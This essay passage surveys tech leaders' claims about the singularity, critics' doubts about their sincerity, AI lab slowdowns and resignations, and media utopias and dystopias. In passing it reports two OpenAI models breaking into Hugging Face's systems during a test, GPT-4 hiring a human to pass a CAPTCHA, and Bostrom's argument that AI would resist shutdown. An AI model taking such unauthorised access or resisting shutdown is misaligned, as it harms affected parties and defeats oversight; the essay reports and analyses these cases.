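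Musk started earlier in the year and has made many more such statements. In early January 2026, on a podcast hosted by Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's partner in Singularity University, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared the singularity to an event horizon, a point of no return, whereas Altman had placed the event horizon before the singularity. Musk also declared 2026 "the year of the Singularity". About two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI might surpass human intelligence as early as that year, and that AI and robotics were the only way to end global poverty (Umeh, 2026, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*). If he is right both that the singularity has begun and that AI has yet to surpass human intelligence, the singularity began before machines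 overtook people. Vinge would not have accepted that, because he defined the singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human minds.

By the start of February, Musk had described a website where AI agents post messages to one another as the beginning of the singularity, as Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another*. In late July he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things". On 22 November he welcomed people to the singularity twice, once when claiming that a new version of Tesla's driving software was 25 times safer and once in a reply announcing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Both statements come from a forum post, *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), which credits a report from The Ticker, so their exact wording is less certain than that of his other statements.

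Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he expected AI to exceed the intelligence of all humanity within about five years, as Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) also reports. This is consistent with his November post, because a machine could be smarter than any single person without being smarter than everyone combined. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum summary of the interview, reports that Musk doubted people would still be in control in ten years and compared the coming gap between AI and humans with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. It also reports that he had earlier put the risk of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but that he thought the momentum was unstoppable and promised an "age of amazing abundance".

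He proposed that competing labs examine each other's best models for a week or two before release. Rivals would have good reason to report faults, and governments could use their complaints to decide when to step in. This could work for faults that show up in a short test, but it would help much less with the problem Bostrom described, in which a machine behaves well only until it no longer has to.

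Electrek (2026), a site that covers electric vehicles, notes that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it did not. His missed prediction is a good reason to discount his dates, but it is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### Leaders who prefer other words

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the singularity by name in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay (not the work of the same title that quotes Kurzweil). He took it to mean that superhuman AI would transform the world within seconds or days, and thought this was wrong because other things besides intelligence usually limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some of the necessary data do not exist, and institutions change slowly. He still thought that "powerful AI", more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, could arrive as early as 2026,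 and might then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That would be a tenfold acceleration, while Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century implies an average acceleration of 200 times.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei warns that AI systems could act against people, help people make biological weapons, help governments seize or keep power, and eliminate jobs. His remedies include export controls on chips and laws that require labs to disclose risks. In June 2026 he told ABC News that government should also be able to block the release of unsafe systems "in a narrow way". The next month, Altman complained that other companies' visions were "quite terrifying", without naming anyone.

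The investor Marc Andreessen takes the opposite view of regulation. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) gives no date for superintelligence. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, quotes the manifesto's claim that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems technology created. Andreessen lists as an enemy the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back when they cannot rule out serious harm. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

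Zuckerberg came to accept the forecast without sharing the fear of it. In a letter of July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, thinks he was copying Altman. Zuckerberg's own contribution was "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help each person pursue goals they chose themselves. He contrasted this with companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He mentioned new safety concerns without describing them, and said Meta would respond by being careful about which models it released openly.

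Suleyman, who moved from DeepMind to Google and later to Microsoft, announced a "humanist superintelligence" team at Microsoft in November 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks as Microsoft Unveils 'Humanist AI'* quotes the team's aim as AI built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity". Suleyman was concerned about a system with no limits on its autonomy. In early 2024, he had argued for combining technical, cultural, legal and political means to keep AI under society's control. However, "humanist" describes what Suleyman wants the AI to be, and building one that reliably stays that way is the unsolved problem that Altman calls alignment.

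In June 2024 Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank has invested heavily in OpenAI, told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people would arrive within about ten years. He did not explain what the 10,000 measures, so it will be hard to judge in 2034 whether he was right.

### LeCun and Kurzweil

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expects machines to match people eventually, but not through larger language models. He argues that because these models learn mostly from text, they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a grasp of the physical world. He wants systems that learn how the world works by observing it, and he expects them to serve as assistants that make people more capable. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to human existence was "complete B.S." His objection to a near-term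 singularity concerns one kind of design, so it would be much weaker if language models gained the abilities he says they lack, or if labs combined the models with other systems that had those abilities.

Kurzweil is still working toward merging humans with AI. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Palo Alto company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. A user would inhale tiny particles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would use them to read or stimulate neurons. Kurzweil said that devices such as smartphones slow down people's access to AI, and that "ultimately we want to merge" the phone with the brain. Subsense has raised $27 million, but it is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement did not work. Kurzweil's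 timetable puts the singularity nearly two decades after 2026, and the merger that is central to it has not happened yet.

| | Date or state claimed | Promised good | Named danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Past the event horizon (June 2025), in the singularity (July 2026), on its eve (December 2026) | Great wealth, new inventions, an end to the common cold | Self-improvement that goes wrong, power in few hands | Common limits on capability and self-improvement |
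| Musk | In the singularity since January 2026; AI exceeds all humanity by about 2031 | Abundance, an end to poverty | People lose control within ten years | Rival labs check each other's models |
| Amodei | Powerful AI possibly from 2026; no sudden singularity | Decades of medical progress in five to ten years | Uncontrolled AI, biological weapons, seizure of power, job losses | Disclosure laws, chip controls, power to block unsafe releases |
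| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence in sight (July 2025) | A personal superintelligence for everyone | New safety concerns, not described | Care over open release |
| Suleyman | No date | AI that serves people | AI with unlimited autonomy | Technical, cultural, legal and political controls |
| Andreessen | No date | A solution to every material problem | Delay | More technology, sooner |
| LeCun | Not through language models alone | Assistants that make people more capable | Dismisses the threat to human existence | New designs that learn how the world works |
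| Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | Minds that grow beyond biological limits | Stronger means of destruction | Merger with machines |

### Fourteen texts, two scores

Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at Cambridge, compared leaders more systematically. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. The doctrine is broader than belief in a singularity, but it includes two usual parts of that belief, the promise of a near-utopia and the claim that technology drives progress.

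He began with 19 people: executives of the leading AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia, partners at four venture capital firms, and Zuckerberg and Musk. In March 2025 he searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. He kept the seven people who had written the most, on the most separate dates, and chose two texts by each. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified.

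Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Some labels mark support for the doctrine or contradiction of it, and others mark how an author responds to a worry about AI, for instance by dismissing it or proposing a fix. He counted the labels per thousand words, gave the more central or forceful ones double weight, and added them into a "pro" total and an "anti" total for each text. From these he calculated two scores:

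adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller total ÷ (pro + anti)

Adherence measures how far a text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0, for a text that argues only one side, to 0.5, for one that gives both sides equal weight. For example, a text with a pro total of 10 and an anti total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided, and his manifesto acknowledged no concerns at all. Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit leaned strongly against it. *Machines of Loving Grace* and an article by Suleyman combined utopian hopes with serious arguments against relying on technology alone, a combination Pérez-Urbina calls "benign techno-optimism". Ten of the 14 texts promised a near-utopia and treated technology as the main or inevitable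 cause of progress.

In every text except Andreessen's manifesto, the author acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina finds this insidious, because readers may come to think that more technology is the natural response to any harm it causes. But someone who took a risk seriously and knew how to reduce it would also describe the risk first and then the response. The scoring has a similar weakness, because a technical remedy adds two points to the pro side whether or not it would work. A leader who proposes better tools for monitoring AI therefore moves closer to "techno-supremacy".

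Pérez-Urbina also reports that the leaders moved further apart after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that most became more favourable to the doctrine. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. However, only Pichai and Khosla wrote one text before the launch and one after it. Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025, and Khosla from neutral in 2017 to strongly favourable in 2024. Taneja wrote both texts before the launch, and the other four leaders wrote both after it. Altman's score rose sharply between a newspaper article in July 2024 and a post on his own site that September. That rise could easily reflect the change of audience, which Pérez-Urbina warns can affect comparisons of texts written close together.

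He also found that four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious confidence in technology dated from after the launch, but so did ten of the 14 texts overall. Five texts picked at random would include at least four of those ten a little more than half the time. His explanation, that commercial competition and rivalry with China pushed leaders towards optimism, is plausible, but the sample is too small to test it.

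Pérez-Urbina is the study's only author and reports no second coder, so nobody knows whether another reader would have labelled the sentences the same way. He describes himself as a "concerned techno-optimist" and the paper as an argument against the doctrine. He presents the scores as a rough guide to the texts, not a measure of what anyone believes. He left out podcasts and social media posts, where Altman and Musk have since declared the singularity.

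## Do leaders believe these stories, or do the stories serve their business?

Many critics think technology leaders talk about superintelligence because the talk is good for business. James O'Sullivan calls it "politics masked as predictions" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. This accusation combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Talk of godlike power may advertise a product. Talk of danger may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and talk of inevitability may convince people that there is no point in objecting. A leader could benefit in all these ways and still believe the forecasts.

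### Power and danger as advertising

Companies that lose money have to give investors some other reason to value them highly. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the promise of superintelligence gives them one. He suggests that the usual business measures may seem irrelevant if a company is building humanity's last invention. He thinks this explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But he also notes that Microsoft put OpenAI's models into many of its products, which is an ordinary reason for a software company to pay for them.

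Anthropic is a clearer case, because the forecast was part of its pitch to investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while it prepared to sell shares to the public. That is roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year, so the figure makes sense only if AI takes over much of the work that people now do. Still, Anthropic had just made a profit for two consecutive quarters, so it depended on the forecast less than O'Sullivan's argument suggests.

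In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), an essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball offers an explanation for why technology leaders would sell a product by warning that it might kill their customers. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose technologies most people can't understand, and that these men imply AI is dangerous because their special genius produced it. A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be extremely capable, so the warning also makes the machine and its makers seem impressive.

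Critics with nothing to sell can unintentionally spread the same message. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about what a product can do and disputes only whether that is good. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives the example of Meta. The writer Cory Doctorow says Zuckerberg keeps offering investors a "mind-control ray", meaning that he exaggerates how well Meta can make people buy things. Anyone who warns that Meta controls minds repeats that exaggeration.

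While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun (2023) praised the paper that introduced the term "criti-hype", which he described as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Meta had its own reasons to want people to worry less, so a reader who discounts Altman's warnings because Altman sells AI has similar grounds to discount LeCun's reassurance. Since the dangers must be "imagined", a warning is criti-hype only if the seller's claim is false, and finding that out means examining the technology.

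The advertising argument explains leaders' promises better than their warnings. A company that only wanted to impress investors could describe the technology's power and leave out the risk of extinction, as Andreessen does in his manifesto. That would be less likely to frighten customers or attract regulators.

### Rules that small companies cannot afford

Some critics think the companies want to attract regulators so that they can influence the rules and turn them to their own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. If a law required safety tests that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the tests, while a company with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. The large company could sensibly support the law even if it thought the tests were useless.

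Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, makes a version of this argument about Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and already did the testing it wanted the government to require of them.

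He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to Anthropic, and that those who earn as much will depend on the same investors. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

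Amodei's more detailed proposals are a better test of the charge. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing modelled on aviation. That example fits either reading, since certification has helped make flying very safe and few companies can afford to certify an airliner. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

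A company trying to capture regulation would normally ask for the opposite, a weak federal law that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei's rules would also fall mainly on companies with the most advanced models, so they would cost small start-ups little. Both points count against the simple version of the charge. But the rules could still make it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders, and he supports three bills to restrain China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are based.

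O'Sullivan, by contrast, thinks talk of extinction helps companies get minimal regulation, because it lets them pose as humanity's indispensable guardians. If asking for rules is taken as evidence that a company wants regulatory capture, and resisting them as evidence that it wants to avoid accountability, no position on regulation could count in its favour. The two charges are compatible if companies want strict rules for future systems and light ones for the products they already sell. That predicts they will resist liability for present harms. Amodei's stated position is the reverse, although records of what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for would be better evidence than an essay.

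### "You can't stop us"

O'Sullivan calls the third strategy "the manufacture of inevitability". When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". People who accept this stop asking whether anyone should build superintelligence and ask only who should get there first, which each company can answer in its own favor. O'Sullivan adds that a forecast of AGI in five to twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to justify huge investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. This fits Son's ten-year forecast well, but not Altman's and Musk's 2026 descriptions of the singularity as imminent or already under way.

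Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". But many people in the industry do not treat the pace of progress as fixed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed, including regulatory capture and the complaint that the industry could, in theory, stop the work itself.

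Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, to explain why labs might not slow down. Suppose each of two labs would most like to race while the other slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer to slow down together.

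The leaders of a lab in this position can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down first. Continuing to race is therefore weak evidence that they are lying about the danger. Asking for a rule is also weak evidence that they are telling the truth, because the lab gives up nothing until a government acts on the request.

### Early warnings and resignations

Some leaders worried about AI before they had AI products to sell. Altman and Musk called AI a threat to humanity before they founded OpenAI, and Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, well before Anthropic existed. However, a warning can also help to raise money for a laboratory that promises to be careful. The 2017 emails in which OpenAI's founders worried about an "AGI dictatorship" are stronger evidence of sincere belief, because the founders were not writing for customers or regulators.

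In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he would not gain from a rise in its valuation, though he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

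*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. This message is unlikely to have been chosen as marketing, since it came ten weeks before a share offering.

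David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company around the start of October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous about safety as nuclear plants and thought they were not "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" that get larger as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

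The resignations are good evidence that Coxon and Robinson were sincere, but much weaker evidence that the chief executives, who stayed, were too. Robinson's account is even evidence against the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, because people who expected a catastrophe would presumably run the company more carefully.

O'Sullivan similarly concludes that the real concern was profit, citing the events of November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. The episode shows that the board could not restrain Altman against the wishes of Microsoft and the staff. It is weaker evidence about what the staff believed, since someone who feared superintelligence could still think Altman was the best person to handle it.

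### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, mostly by predicting text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects.

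In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic voluntarily accepted a real setback. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had dismissed the company's talk of a global slowdown, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The delay is some evidence against that view.

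But the six-week delay may do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic continued its other research and can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November.

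Amodei also promised that, for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the details, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Häggström and Lifland both take the danger very seriously, so people can fear it without trusting the companies.

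These estimates measure the delay's effect on safety, but the delay is evidence of Amodei's motive only if Anthropic loses something by it. A model released six weeks late could lose a lot of revenue even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Anthropic also has business reasons for the delay. The weights are among its most valuable property, and better alignment should make the product more reliable, so a company with no fear of extinction might have made the same decision.

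The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest on record, so it could not reduce what the company raised. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the shares had slipped below their $83 offer price the week before. They rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, although other news could also have affected the price that morning.

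Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That is true, but Amodei had published his call for slower progress while Anthropic was preparing the offering, when the call could still have put buyers off. I think publishing it then is better evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay.

### Belief, interest and truth

Leaders' beliefs can match their business interests because people choose their work partly based on what they believe. Someone who expects AGI soon, and trusts themselves to build it carefully, has a reason to start an AI company. Investors who also expect AGI soon have a reason to fund it, and the belief is comfortable to keep if the company succeeds. Ball thinks technology leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

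Amodei's strategy makes it very hard to separate his beliefs from his company's interests. He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful and successful company pushes its competitors to copy its safety practices. He says this works better if the company is in the lead, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this theory, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially can also count as helping safety. Coxon told Mills that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

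The best evidence that a leader believes a forecast is conduct that would be likely if the leader believed it and unlikely otherwise. Speeches are weak evidence because insincere leaders may give them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds that an executive is sincere. If 90 percent of sincere executives and 80 percent of insincere ones would call for regulation, hearing such a call raises the probability of sincerity only to 53 percent. If 30 percent of sincere executives and 3 percent of insincere ones would make a large sacrifice, seeing that sacrifice raises the probability from 50 percent to 91 percent.

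A company would give stronger evidence of belief if it held back a profitable model while a competitor overtook it, or lobbied for a law that hurt it more than its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier temporary slowdown that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Such pacing would let outsiders check whether a company kept its promises once they became expensive.

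Even a complete answer about motives would not settle whether the forecasts are true. Accepting or rejecting a claim only because of its source is the genetic fallacy. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) likewise write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone. O'Sullivan thinks the fundamental question is who benefits when people believe that AGI is coming, but whether it is coming matters at least as much to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

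A speaker's motive matters when their word is the only evidence. Executives often describe unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, so it is reasonable to discount those claims. Bostrom's argument is different because readers can check each step. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. He called a 10 percent chance of extinction "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. His independence is a reason to believe he is sincere, but it does not make the estimate more reliable.

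## What utopias and dystopias do the media offer?

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Vinge, Kurzweil or Bostrom. Films, magazine covers and headlines turn the forecasts into stories, most of which end in paradise or ruin. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four recurring hopes and paired each with a fear.

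### Four hopes and four fears

Immortality is the hope that AI will conquer disease and ageing, so that people live much longer or even forever. Cave and Dihal pair it with inhumanity, the fear that people will change so much in the process that they lose their identity. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), a dying AI researcher's wife and a friend upload his mind to a computer, and the friend soon doubts that the result is still him.

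Ease is the hope of a life without work, and obsolescence is the fear that nobody will need people any more. In *WALL·E* (2008), machines do everything for the passengers on a spaceship, who can barely walk.

Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires, for instance as a perfect friend. The matching fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. Senses of Cinema's *AI at the Movies and the Second Coming* gives the example of *Her* (2013), whose hero falls in love with an operating system while divorcing his wife.

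Dominance is the hope of power over others, mainly through better weapons, and uprising is the fear that the machines that provide this power will turn on the people who built them. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity.

Kurzweil's forecast is mainly about immortality. He answers the fear that merging with machines will make people inhuman by insisting that they will still be human. Bostrom's forecast resembles an uprising, except that the machine is still pursuing the goal its designers gave it and people happen to be in the way. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), nearly all serious accounts of the singularity reject the robot uprising and attribute the danger to machines being as indifferent to people as people have been to less intelligent species.

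Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, combined the two forecasts for readers of the blog Wait But Why. He opened the post with a quotation from Bostrom and subtitled it "Our Immortality or Our Extinction". Cave and Dihal's scheme pairs immortality with losing oneself rather than with dying. Urban took the best outcome from one pair and the worst from another, which makes the choice look starker than in either author's work.

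Cave and Dihal think control determines whether people see the hope or the fear. A perfect servant or soldier would need a mind of its own, and so could refuse to serve. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". This is a good explanation for the fear of an uprising but a weaker one for the fear of obsolescence, because the passengers in *WALL·E* decline when machines serve them too well.

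The scheme also comes from English-language Western stories. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarizes four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, notes that Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool than as a servant. The report's example of a friend is Astro Boy, a robot who was a comic-book hero from 1952 to 1968.

### Why the machines usually rebel

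The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots destroy their makers. Journalists soon wrote about real computers in similar terms. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes early newspaper reports that people might become "victims of their own brain products", and that a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer was "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

The Royal Society's workshops identified several reasons why stories favour disaster. Plots need conflict, so a perfect world is dull. Studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. Film and television also need bodies on screen, and the easiest way to put an AI into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Beth Singler, a Cambridge researcher, says more simply in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "dystopia can be fun".

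Newspapers illustrate stories about AI with images from these films. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets illustrate discussions of AI safety with the Terminator, and explained that journalists short of time use stock images. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal write in *Scary Robots* that tabloids frequently put the T-800, the film's killer robot, beside fairly innocuous news about AI.

The picture shows a robot because a network's reasons can't be photographed, but it suggests that a dangerous AI would have a metal body and hate people. Bostrom's argument depends on neither, and the film's plot is closer to it. Skynet is a computer network that attacks because it perceives people as a threat, as Baker (2024) recounts in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*. Bostrom likewise thinks that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off.

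Frightening stories can still be useful. Some workshop participants thought that fear of nuclear disaster had helped engineers build safety into their work from the start. The Terminator may be less useful, because an engineer who sees no sign of hatred in a machine might conclude that it is safe.

Accounts of real AI systems can also resemble film plots. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told viewers of the talk show *Morning Joe* that when GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, it went to a website for hiring human helpers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about machines that want to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about people than about language models.

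That essay appeared in April 2026, three months before two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in weakens the essay's argument, since the models did go after another company's resources without anyone asking them to. But they were trying to complete a test, so they were much more like Bostrom's paperclip counter than Skynet.

### Time and Fortune welcome the singularity

In February 2011 Time put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover under the words "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Kurzweil, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, had set 2045 as the date of a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He expected technology to make immortality feasible, but the cover applied his date for the whole transformation to immortality, its most attractive result.

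Lev Grossman's article inside was more careful. He asked readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex" and wrote that the singularity was no more science fiction than a weather forecast is. The comparison is generous, because meteorologists can improve their methods by checking their forecasts the next day, and singularity forecasters can't do this when no one has ever observed a singularity.

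The cover ran on every edition of the magazine worldwide. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called it the most mainstream endorsement of the idea so far, and Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* found the article "pretty respectful" of believers. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* instead told its readers that the human species might become obsolete by 2045, and that Time had said so "ominously". Readers of the two magazines therefore got immortality and obsolescence from the same article in the same week. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns on the ethics of biotechnology, asked *Isn't It Time to Focus on the Real Future?*

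Twelve years later, Time's tone had reversed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has written a book about how the press covers technology companies, recalls in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that Time's June 2023 cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word.

Fortune's coverage changed in a different way. Its 2007 profile of Kurzweil, *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), began by observing that most people who predicted brain-enhancing robots in the bloodstream would have their sanity questioned. In November 2026 the magazine published a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity". Time's contents page in 2011 had instead welcomed readers to "the Singularity *movement*", a group of people with an unusual belief. Fortune's title implied that the singularity had already begun, although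 the magazine also asked in the package whether it had.

One article in the package, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), quotes two people on each of three questions: whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it, and whether it will become conscious. On merging, Kurzweil says that going beyond limits is "who we are", while the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". These two views match Cave and Dihal's pair of immortality and inhumanity almost exactly.

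The layout also makes separate statements by Amodei and Altman look like an argument between them. Amodei describes how Anthropic encourages its model, Claude, to think of itself as an ethical person. Directly below, Altman says he gets nervous when he hears that people think they can keep training a model because it is "a nice guy". The editors took Amodei's words from his January essay and Altman's from a September podcast, and Altman doesn't name anyone.

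All the speakers except Schneider run, work for or advise a company that develops AI or brain implants. In the quotations, none of the six speakers questions whether a singularity is coming. Fortune is a business magazine, so its interest in executives is natural, but quoting LeCun or another sceptic would have given readers a wider range of views.

### Two warnings from 2025

In April 2025, a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a website that tells the story of the next few years almost month by month, beside charts that change as the reader scrolls. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. The reader then chooses between two endings. In one, developers keep racing and AI exterminates humanity. In the other, they slow down and people prosper, but a small committee holds enormous power.

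The detail makes the scenario easy to imagine but the exact sequence less likely. If each of a story's ten steps has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 35 percent chance of coming true. The team offered it as one concrete possibility, so a wrong step would not refute the general warning. Ali Farhadi, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence.

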